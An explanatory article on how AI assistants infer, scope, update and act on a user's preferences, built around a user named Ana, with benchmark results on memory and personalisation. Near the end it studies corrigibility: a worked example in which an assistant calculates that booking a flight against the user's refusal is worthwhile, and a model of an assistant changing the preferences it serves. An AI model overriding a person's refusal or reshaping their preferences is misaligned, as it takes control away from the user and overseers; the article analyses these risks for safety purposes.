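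D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias. β falls to one half when D reaches θ, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98. An answer with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly affects the estimate of the person's preferences. Because D depends on what the person chose, a sound answer to a trick question keeps nearly full weight.

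Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke known biases. They simulated the feedback, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training on this feedback, about 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with a varying β. The method worked only where the judging model could detect the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for every bias it detected over 85% of the time, and by at most one point for those it detected at close to chance.

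Those questions had correct answers, but Ana's choice of flight doesn't. If the assistant discounts her choice of C over A, her other two answers put A first. If it discounts A over B, B comes first, and if it discounts B over C, C does. Which flight she gets therefore depends on which answer the judging model discounts. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend the method on the grounds that it targets only biases psychologists have long studied. The method is easier to justify for errors of arithmetic or probability than for a taste that the judging model rates as odd.

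### Keeping only the rankings she never contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the two stay unranked, so there is no need to decide which answer was the mistake.

The rule still gives a cycle when applied to Ana's three pairwise answers. Suppose the assistant then shows her all three flights at once and she picks A. She has never chosen B when A was available, so A ranks above B. She has never chosen C when B was available, so B ranks above C. She chose C over A when she saw only those two, but she chose A when she saw all three, so the rule doesn't rank A and C against each other. If all three flights are available, the assistant can recommend A, but if B sells out, it has no basis for choosing between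 A and C.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a cycle, provided the person's choice from every finite set of options is known. The rule also never ranks another available option above the one she chose. Of all the rules with that property, theirs ranks the most pairs of options.

However, a single mistaken answer erases a ranking. If Ana prefers A to B but answers wrongly 10% of the time, the chance that she answers the same question correctly ten times in a row is only 35%. Repeating the question therefore makes the assistant more likely to lose the ranking. A practical version would have to tolerate a few contradictions, and its designers would have to decide how many. Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst exclude choices that a person made while confused or manipulated, which again raises the question of who decides what counts as a mistake.

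### Letting her resolve the conflict, or leaving it open

The assistant can point out the contradiction to Ana. The statistician Leonard Savage once found a contradiction in his own answers, as Infante and colleagues recount. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and saw that the prizes within each pair differed only on the first 11 tickets. Both pairs offered the same choice on those tickets, so he changed one of his answers.

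Ana's rule of counting attributes ignores how large the differences are. Suppose A costs 140 euros and takes 11 hours, B costs 160 euros and takes 5 hours, and C costs 320 euros and takes 7 hours. When the assistant shows her these figures next to her answers, she sees that B would save her six hours for 20 euros more than A, and she changes her answer from A to B. She already preferred B to C, so B is now her first choice regardless of how she ranks A and C.

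She may not be able to resolve every conflict. One rule that Cailloux and Destercke describe leaves the conflicting options unranked. Each flight scores 2 for the best value on an attribute, 1 for the middle and 0 for the worst. One flight ranks above another if it wins on at least two attributes, unless it scores two points lower on the third. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two attributes, which would form a cycle. If A scores two points below B on speed, B two below C on comfort, and C two below A on price, the rule ranks none of them above another.

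The assistant can also keep a set of utility functions instead of one, and rank two options only when every function in the set agrees. No utility function fits Ana's original three answers, so the set would be empty until she withdrew one or the assistant allowed for errors. Suppose her remaining answers suggest she would pay between 10 and 30 euros to save an hour. If two flights are equally comfortable and one saves two hours for 10 euros extra, every function ranks the faster flight higher. If it costs 40 euros extra, the functions disagree and the assistant leaves the two flights unranked. More answers will narrow the range if the assistant merely lacked evidence, but if Ana's preference is incomplete, some of the range will remain however many questions she answers.

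Bernheim and Rangel's rule can amount to the same thing. Suppose Ana follows one consistent utility function when a website lists flights by price and another when it lists them by duration. The rule then keeps exactly the rankings on which both functions agree.

### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

Behaviour can also conflict with what a person says about it afterwards. Ana often watches cookery videos until one in the morning, and she has deleted the app twice. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a user as having two sides. After each video, with probability p, it appeals to her impulsive side and she watches another without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stop. Each video gives the reflective side an average value v until it has had enough, and q is the probability that it still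 wants more after any given video. For each video she watches, she also gives up W, the value of what she could have done instead.

Until her reflective side has had enough, Ana watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos, and each one costs her W. If she opens the app at all, this gives

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

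average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Change to the videos | p | q | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these changes double the average session to ten videos, but one reduces her benefit to zero and the other doubles it. A system that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If p rises further, each visit leaves her worse off on average, so her reflective side keeps her away and the session length drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. A company that tested ever more compelling videos would see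 session length rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

The company in this model wants to help its users but harms them because it treats time spent as a measure of benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that everything compelling is bad. If a video is both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile, the user benefits, up to a point. To tell which kind of video it is recommending, Ana's assistant needs evidence besides her viewing time. It could ask her the next morning whether the evening was well spent.

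The model counts only the reflective side's benefit as Ana's own. This is a normative assumption that gives no weight to whatever pleasure her impulsive side gets from the eighth video.

### Is there a consistent chooser inside?

Infante and colleagues object to the idea that people have a consistent set of preferences that we could find by removing the errors from their inconsistent choices. They call the imagined holder of these preferences the inner rational agent, and argue that psychology gives no reason to believe it exists.

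Their main example is a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not give him a ranking of the two. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front. So even if all of Joe's mistakes were removed, his choice may still depend on how the food is arranged.

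Appealing to a person's reflective side doesn't resolve the contradictions either. In psychological theories with two systems of thought, slow deliberation evolved later than the automatic system and supports it. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect deliberation to produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

This objection counts against Kleinberg and colleagues, who treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's actual ones, and against Horter and colleagues, who assume that biases hide a true preference. It has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who infer rankings from choices and accept that some rankings will be missing. But Infante and colleagues find the resulting rankings rather unhelpful, and argue that excluding suspect choices to get more rankings is another attempt to purify preferences.

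Defenders of purified preferences reply that their view doesn't require a second person inside the first. They argue that if someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, these facts are reason enough to think she would rather have fruit. Infante and colleagues accept some clear cases, such as a customer who pays more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. In a follow-up note, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) also acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose views they had criticised, does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

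Another reply defines purified preferences as those a person would have if she were consistent, without assuming that any part of her mind already holds them. But reversing any one of Ana's three answers about flights would make her consistent, and each reversal would put a different flight first, so consistency alone doesn't determine her purified preferences.

The economists in this debate usually have to judge people's welfare from a distance, but an assistant can ask Ana. It doesn't matter much whether her answer reveals an old preference or creates a new one, as long as she has seen the relevant facts and stands by it. But if the preference is new, the way the assistant presents the flights helps create it, so neutral wording is important here too. If she says either flight is fine, the assistant should book one without recording that she prefers it.

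## Handling preferences that depend on the situation or change over time

Ana used to like long answers with caveats. Since starting a new job in September, she has read most answers on her phone between meetings, so she tells her AI assistant to keep them short. A week later she asks whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets. The assistant replies in one line, and she writes back that she needs a full answer for this.

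Ana has two consistent preferences about answer length with different scopes, meaning that they apply in different situations. She also had an older preference for long answers in general, which no longer holds. If the assistant stores only a single preference about length, it now has a contradiction, because she appears to prefer short answers to long ones and also the reverse.

### Utility that depends on the situation

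To represent this, the utility function must take the situation as a second input, u(option, situation). The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that both utilities are now calculated for the situation she is in.

Suppose a short answer is worth 2 more to Ana than a long one for everyday questions, but 2 less for questions about medicine. She then picks the short answer 88% of the time for everyday questions and 12% of the time for medical ones. If one question in ten is about medicine, she picks short answers about 80% of the time overall. An assistant that ignores the situation concludes that short answers are worth 1.4 more to her everywhere and gives her short answers about her medicine, which could do real harm. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on everyday decisions and found that a stored note saying the user "prefers short, simple answers" raised the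 share of answers missing critical information from 4–16% to 12–64%.

Ana's answers are fairly consistent within each situation but differ between situations. This suggests that her preference depends on the situation, since random error would make her answers vary within each situation.

Distinguishing more situations, however, leaves less data for each one. Suppose the utility gap is only 1, so that each choice matches her preference 73% of the time. The assistant has seen 60 choices, six of them about medicine, and in each situation it uses whichever length she has picked more often.

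| Situations the assistant distinguishes | Choices in each | How often it gets the length right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 90% |
| Two: medicine and everything else | 6 and 54 | 99% |
| Twenty | 3 | 82% |
| Sixty | 1 | 73% |

If the assistant treats all her choices as one situation, it is wrong about medicine every time. If it divides them into sixty situations, it has only one choice to learn from in each, and does worse than if it had ignored the situation. The number of possible situations also grows quickly with the number of facts used to define them. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is at home, alone or in a hurry, define 1,024 situations.

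A compromise is to learn a general preference and adjust it only as evidence from a particular situation comes in:

estimate for a situation = (n × estimate from its own choices + k × general estimate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of choices in that situation, and k sets how many it takes to outweigh the general estimate. Suppose the general estimate is +1 in favour of short answers, her choices about medicine point to −1, and k is 3. After one such choice the estimate for medicine is +0.5, after three it is 0, and after four it is negative, so the assistant switches to long answers. If she says she doesn't want short answers about her medication, it can switch at once. If she explains that she wants short answers because she reads them between meetings, the assistant can also guess that she may want a longer reply to a question she types at home on Sunday.

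Many preferences need no adjustment. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues) distinguishes stable preferences, which hold in every context, from situational ones. Ana's rule about meat is stable, so learning it separately for each situation would waste data.

### Inferring the scope from past conversations

Early tests checked only whether a model followed a fixed preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used conversations in which a user mentions, for example, a dislike of jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models respected such preferences less than 10% of the time. A reminder to consider what the user had said raised GPT-4o's accuracy on restaurant recommendations from 7% to 98%, so the model still had the information.

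*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users whose preferences depend on the situation. One is a researcher who wants classical methods in proofs for Dr Chen, who dislikes anything else, but computational methods in papers with Dr Park, who encourages them. The researcher only hints at these preferences while criticising drafts. A model has to work out from eight past conversations what the researcher will want in a ninth.

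The test has 756 such histories, divided equally into three kinds. In the simplest kind, at least one earlier conversation involves the same situation and the same preference. The second kind adds a conflicting preference from a different situation, as with the two doctors. In the third, the user's preference in the same situation has reversed over time.

Kim and colleagues split each preference into separate requirements, about three on average, and compared them with the requirements that each of ten models inferred. More than half of the requirements each model listed were wrong or irrelevant, and no model found more than 65% of the real ones. Models that inferred preferences better also wrote more suitable answers (a correlation of 0.76). The histories were only about 8,000 tokens long, so length is unlikely to explain the failures. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and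 the simulated users expressed their preferences less directly than Ana, who would probably just say that Dr Chen hates simulations.

### Applying a preference where it does not belong

Current assistants often keep preferences in a memory that the model reads before every answer. This makes the model less likely to overlook a preference, but more likely to apply one when it shouldn't.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps the stored preference and the wording of the request fixed and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who accepts only hand-brewed, single-origin coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. In the first version, her prepaid wristband has plenty of credit. In the second, it has only enough for the self-service urn, so she still has the preference, but it should no longer decide the answer.

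The 1,227 pairs of situations are built from 45 preferences. The situations differ in details such as who is present, who the purchase is for, how much time or money there is, and how the user feels. Lu and colleagues gave eight models a list of 16 memories that included the preference. In the first task, the models chose from four ready-made replies. They succeeded on a pair only if they followed the preference in the first situation and set it aside in the second while still dealing with the request. Success rates ranged from 23.6% to 66.4%. In the second task, the models wrote their own answers, and the rates fell to between 3.6% and 18.3%. The models used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs.

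The coffee example shows how choosing a reply differs from writing one. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply recommending the urn when it saw the four options, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and buy a better coffee elsewhere later. An automatic judge counted this as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with the model. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed almost completely about when each preference applied, but they saw revised versions of the situations, not the ones in the test. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both possibilities ("this if you're alone, that if you have company"), which are sometimes what a user needs. Even so, these objections would have to apply to most of the pairs to explain success rates this low.

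Shortening the list of memories to five did not solve the problem. Models were also given a stricter instruction, which said that a preference can be true but not applicable. When Claude Opus 5 chose among replies, this instruction reduced how often it wrongly used a preference from 11.5% to 3.6%. The instruction had much less effect on written answers.

A model can correctly decide that a preference doesn't fit a situation and still use it when writing. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) separate three steps: registering whether a preference fits the situation, deciding whether to apply it, and writing an answer that follows the decision. They tested open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. When Gemma-4-31B only had to decide, it correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that were out of place in formal messages. When it wrote the messages, it used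 those preferences anyway, with an average score of 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they showed.

The models' internal activations still contained information about which preferences were appropriate. Jang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations, and it could identify the suitable preferences before a model began writing. They then had the models state a decision about each preference before answering. Most of the remaining errors were wrong decisions that the answer then followed. The smallest model rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to answer.

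To see what changed, they measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying a preference:

score = ln P(apply) − ln P(suppress)

A positive score means the model applies the preference. Just telling the model that it would have to answer afterwards raised the scores of both suitable and unsuitable preferences, but mostly preserved their order. Suppose Ana's preference for short answers scores +3 for a question about recipes and −1 for a question about her tablets. If both scores rise by 2, they become +5 and +1, and the model gives short answers to both questions. Subtracting 2 restores the right decisions. Jang and colleagues estimated the shift on separate data and subtracted it, which reduced unwanted uses of preferences and kept most of the wanted ones.

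This correction requires access to the model's probabilities. Builders without it can have the model label each preference before it answers, which reduced unwanted use in every test of the non-reasoning models. In Gemma's formal messages, the score for unwanted use fell from 9.4 to 1.8, but the score for using preferences that belonged also fell, from 8.2 to 6.8. Requesting the labels in a separate call that doesn't mention an answer may work better still, since that usually produced the best decisions.

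### Memories that lose their limits

A model can't apply a limit that isn't in its memory. Suppose Ana's assistant offers to book aisle seats from now on, and she replies, "Yes, on long flights." If the assistant stores "Ana wants aisle seats", it loses the restriction to long flights. It might have stored the same sentence even if she had ignored the offer.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 160 scenarios. In each one, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking. Depending on the version, the user accepts, accepts only for certain situations, or moves on without responding. When a matching case comes up later, the assistant should act if she agreed to the arrangement for that situation, and otherwise ask her. It gets credit for a pair of cases only if it correctly acts in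 one and asks in the other.

The researchers combined four models with six memory setups, including one with no memory. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.23 for telling accepted proposals from ignored ones, and from 0 to 0.43 for respecting the limits of an accepted proposal. An assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to act or ask would average 0.25, and one that always made the same choice would score 0.

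Remembering more did not reliably help. When the researchers added the text of past proposals to one model's memory system, it carried out ignored proposals 53% of the time, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal did help. In one comparison, the same model's score for distinguishing accepted proposals from ignored ones rose from 0.09 to 0.34, and its score for respecting limits rose from 0.17 to 0.37. The models were mostly small, cheap versions, so larger ones may do better. But in Ana's case, the information is lost when the assistant writes the memory, so a better model reading "Ana wants aisle seats" could not recover what she said about long flights.

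### When a life event changes the preference

Ana told her assistant about her new job before she said anything about shorter answers, but a perceptive friend might have guessed that she would want them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make such guesses. The paper writes the user's reward as R(x, r; uₜ), where x is the conversation, r is a response and uₜ is the user's state at time t, so the reward depends on time as well as the situation.

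Nobody can observe uₜ in real conversations, so Li and colleagues invented it for 360 simulated users. They gave the users linked preferences, generated life events that changed two to five preferences at once, and then had language models write six months of conversations to match. The users mention the events but don't say at the time which preferences have changed. One user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, finds stories comforting after a breakup in September. After a fire at the restaurant and then a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate in December, she asks for a confidence boost, and a model has to pick the best of five replies, which include a story and a three-step plan.

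The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Random guessing would score 20%, and ten models scored lower than that. Models could score below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the full history. This removed the questions where the right reply looked best on its own.

These totals don't show how much of the difficulty comes from change. On average, the models were right about 25.1% of changed preferences and 27.9% of unchanged ones, so they did badly on both. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Most of that excess comes from questions written by one of the three language models that generated the data, where the figure was 38.2%. For the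 other two, it was 25.7% and 24.6%, about what an even spread would give. Outdated replies made up a much larger share of errors in some variants of the test, including 54.3% with a looser filter on the questions.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what two newer models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
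|---|---|---|
| The full history, about 117,000 tokens | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations, about 5,300 tokens | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing more than 100,000 tokens of irrelevant conversation did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change did help, although for Gemini 4 Argon an irrelevant sentence in the same place added 4.6 points, so some of its 11-point gain may be chance. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong when the change was stated, so failing to infer the change can't be its only problem.

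The intended answers are also debatable in some cases. For example, someone who enjoys Socratic discussion may still enjoy it after becoming a chief executive. Three people saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended one in 86.7% of 60 cases, so people can usually make the inference.

Memory systems that search for messages similar to the current question are badly suited to this task. For example, a conversation about a fire shares few words with a request for a confidence boost. Keyword search found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the search results, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%.

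Favouring recent messages isn't enough either. *CAPTURE* (2026) tested memory systems on the same simulated users. A system that favoured recent messages scored about the same as a purpose-built one on revising beliefs (0.79 against 0.78), but lower on resolving contradictions (0.58 against 0.72).

### Why the old value can win even after an update

Even if Ana says outright that she now wants short answers, the assistant can still follow her old preference if it remains in the text that the model reads. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, had users update their preferences several times in one conversation and then asked models for the current value. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a classifier applied to its internal activations still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The activations contained the current value, but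 the model's attention favoured the old ones.

Models gave outdated answers more often when the old value was repeated, even if the user said it was out of date. Moving such a reminder closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no such errors in that test, but newer models failed on harder material. After reading logs of 2,048 warehouse and software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both were right in all 40 cases when they read a summary of the current state instead.

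This is a reason for Ana's assistant to store outdated preferences but leave them out of what the model reads before an ordinary answer. With a note like "used to like long answers, now prefers short ones", the model would read the outdated preference every time.

### How often life events change what people want

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to make their simulated users realistic. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points. The share was 45.7% for changes of at least two points and 69.6% for changes of at least one.

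Some of this movement would have happened anyway, because people don't give identical ratings twice. The 17.5% figure has no comparison group of people who experienced no event, so we can't tell how much of the movement the events caused. Nearly everyone in the study was under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Despite these limits, the result suggests that a system can sensibly assume by default that most events don't dramatically change people's preferences, even the ones people expected to be affected.

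The assistant should therefore pay closer attention after a life event. In the study, each of the six preferences moved by three points or more in at least 8% of events. Suppose the assistant thinks the chance that Ana has changed her mind about short answers is 2% in an ordinary month and 8% after a new job. She chooses the length she doesn't prefer 12% of the time, so she is 7.4 times as likely to choose a long answer if her preference has changed. In an ordinary month, one long choice raises the probability of a change from 2% to 13%, and a second raises it to 53%. After a new job, the same two choices raise it from 8% to 39% and then to 83%.

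This calculation leaves out the possibility that both choices were about medicine. In that case, a preference specific to medical questions explains them better than a general change, and the assistant can ask, "Do you want longer answers only for medical questions, or for everything?" The assistant may also have changed her preference itself, if she has come to expect short answers after weeks of getting them.

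### A record format

The assistant can keep track of all this by storing a scope, source, date and confidence with each preference. Confidence here means the probability that Ana would confirm the preference, within that scope, if the assistant asked her today.

| Preference | Scope | Source | Date | Confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Everyday questions, on her phone | Her request, then 41 of 47 choices | September, confirmed in December | 90% | Active |
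| Full answers with reservations | Medicine | Her reply about the cold remedy | September | 85% | Active |
| Full answers with reservations | All questions | Her choices before the new job | March | – | Superseded |
| Fish but no meat | Her own meals | Her statement | January | 99% | Active |
| Aisle seat | Long flights | The assistant's proposal, which she accepted for long flights | May | 95% | Active |
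| No garlic | Dinner on 12 November | Her request, for a guest | November | – | Expired |

The source column separates what Ana said from what the assistant inferred or proposed, a distinction that the memory systems in Chen and colleagues' study tended to lose. The scope column also shows whose preference it is. For example, the entry "her own meals" keeps the assistant from imposing Ana's diet on her guests.

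Existing systems use similar fields. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write records that consist of a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. A claim can be active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted, meaning the user has asked the assistant to stop using it, whether or not it is still true. HabitusMem did better than other memory systems on a test of personalised answers and a test of tasks such as ordering food. Its records contain no numerical confidence, so the model that reads them has to assess the evidence itself. In *STARK* (2026), a language model lists the episodes that support each preference and the system computes a confidence from the list, which is safer than having a language model make up a percentage.

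HabitusMem also keeps the raw history and writes new records when the request or the history changes. This is slower than updating a stored summary, but a mistake in one set of records doesn't become permanent. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both did worse with their own notes than with the original conversations, so Ana's assistant should keep those conversations too, if she agrees.

### When to expire a preference and when to ask again

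Some records expire at a known time, as the request for no garlic does after the dinner. Ordinary software should enforce these expiry dates, because a model may identify a date as past and still act on the expired record. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) describes 116 cases in which a model identified an appointment as over and then told the user to prepare for it. Models did much better when the input stated plainly how the date related to the present.

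Other preferences fade gradually. If a preference has a probability h of changing each month, and nothing new confirms it, its confidence after t months is

confidence = starting confidence × (1 − h)ᵗ

If h is 2%, a confidence of 90% falls to 71% after a year. Ana's rule about meat might have an h of 0.2%, so a confidence of 99% would fall only to 97%. The assistant can estimate h for different kinds of preference from how often its users revise them. Confidence rises again each time Ana makes a choice that fits the record, so the assistant rarely needs to ask about preferences she uses daily.

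When an assistant is unsure whether a preference still holds, it should ask the person rather than delete the preference. If Ana had a nut allergy, an assistant that forgot it after she hadn't mentioned it for two years could seriously harm her. The assistant should keep a restriction like that until she withdraws it herself.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists five things an assistant can do with a preference: ask about it if it is unknown, confirm it if it is unclear, act on it, offer several options, or revise it. Its list of errors includes asking too much, acting on an outdated preference, and revising a belief about a preference that never changed. To avoid asking too much, the assistant can wait until an uncertain preference affects something it is about to do. After Ana mentions her new job, it can wait until she next wants a flight and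 ask whether she would still pay extra to go direct, rather than sending her a questionnaire about everything the job might change. The flight question is worth asking because an employer may now be paying, and a wrong booking would waste far more of her time than the question would. The assistant doesn't need to ask how long she wants an answer to be. It can give her the short version, offer more, and record whether she accepts.

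## Acting on an uncertain estimate

Ana has a conference in Copenhagen. Her assistant has found a cheap flight that lands at eleven at night and a more expensive one that lands at six, and neither is refundable. Her past choices suggest she would take the cheap one. The assistant can buy it now or ask her first.

Suppose a correct booking is worth 10 to her and a wrong one costs her 40. A question costs 2, because it interrupts her, and settles the matter. If p is the probability that the assistant has picked the right flight, then

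value of booking = 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

value of asking = 10 − 2 = 8

Booking is better only if p is above 96%. At 90% it is worth 5, so the assistant should ask even though it is probably right. If a mistake costs 5 instead of 40, the value of booking is 15p − 5, and about 87% is enough. In general, the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of asking

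The assistant can sometimes reduce the harm a mistake would do instead. Suppose a refundable fare leaves Ana worse off by 1 whatever happens, but reduces the harm from a wrong booking from 40 to 5.

| Confidence | Non-refundable ticket | Refundable ticket | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 8.25 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 8.85 | 8 |

Between about 93% and 97%, the refundable ticket is the best choice.

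These thresholds depend on accurate confidence figures. An assistant that reports 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time will book without asking, and each such booking is worth 5 to Ana, while asking would have been worth 8. Even the 2.7-point average error of Lee and colleagues' method matters here, because the 96% threshold is only 4 points below certainty.

The calculation also assumes that Ana reads the question. If she is used to tapping "approve", she may miss half of the wrong flights. At 90% confidence, asking is then worth 5.5, barely more than booking without asking. If she misses two thirds, asking is worth less than booking without asking.

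### Why uncertainty gives a system reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied a more general form of this choice. In an assistance game, which they introduced in 2016, a person and a machine both aim to give the person a high reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine has to learn it from what she does, including when she stops the machine.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers, examines whether such a machine would let her stop it. If u is the value to her of the machine's planned action, going ahead gives the average of u, and dropping the plan gives 0. If the machine waits for her decision, she allows the action when u is positive and blocks it when u is negative, so

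E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

where E means the average over what the machine believes. With the Copenhagen flight at 90% confidence, booking is worth 5, and letting Ana decide is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. (This leaves out the cost of interrupting her.) Nobody has to program the machine to obey. It does better by its own measure if she can overrule it, as long as it is unsure what she wants.

When the machine is 99% confident, the advantage of waiting shrinks to 0.4. If Ana also decides wrongly 5% of the time, waiting is worth about 9.4 and booking 9.5, so the machine books. Booking would be reasonable if the machine's confidence were justified.

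The main objection is that a machine can be confident and wrong. Suppose Ana phones her father every evening at ten, but the assistant's model has no feature for this. The model gives a 99.5% probability that the late flight suits her. When she says no, the assistant applies Bayes' rule, assuming that she chooses wrongly 5% of the time, and still finds a 91% probability that her refusal is a mistake. It calculates a value of 5.6 for booking the flight against her wishes and 0 for dropping it.

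Ryan Carey worked out formal cases of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) and argued that a machine's obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something simpler than a correct model of the person's reward, such as one small part that engineers have verified. A defender of assistance games can reply that a well-built system never rules anything out completely, so further objections will change its estimate. In this example, a second "no" is enough if Ana's errors are independent, but the assistant may pay before she can say it. A fixed rule against buying anything she has just refused inconveniences her very little, and it works even if the assistant's estimate is badly wrong.

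### Agents that spend money and send messages

A wrong estimate of Ana's preferences used to produce an answer she could ignore, but an agent can now act on it. In September, Meta (2026) introduced Muse, a personal agent that can book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and make payments for its user. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, but checks with them before it sends an email or makes a purchase. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user.

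CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI's agents, called dots, can make travel arrangements and schedule meetings. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before it acts. In November, OpenAI gave some American subscribers' dots a way to pay. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. By December 2, dots had reached ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

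Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

A separate check partly answers Carey's objection, because it need not rely on the agent's estimate of what the user wants. But a ticket can pass every security check, stay within all of Ana's rules and still be for the wrong flight. Asking Ana before every purchase catches more of these errors, but she then has to approve a carton of milk as well as a flight. She could instead let her assistant spend up to 40 euros on groceries without asking. Spending limits don't help with messages, which cost nothing to send. If the assistant turns down a wedding invitation because she usually turns down Saturday events, the refusal has already been sent by the time she sees it.

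### Changing the preferences it serves

An assistant that is right about what Ana wants today may also change what she wants next month. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward function itself change. At each moment the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, and a transition function gives the probability of what follows for both:

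T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The person then judges what happened by a reward function that depends on θ, so they can give the same week two different ratings.

Suppose Ana wants to cook more. Each week the assistant can encourage her, reassure her that takeaway is fine, or say nothing about it. She would always rate saying nothing 0. One week of reassurance is enough to change her mind permanently.

| Who gives the rating | A week of encouragement | A week of reassurance |
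|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 2 | −3 |
| Ana once she has stopped minding | −4 | 4 |

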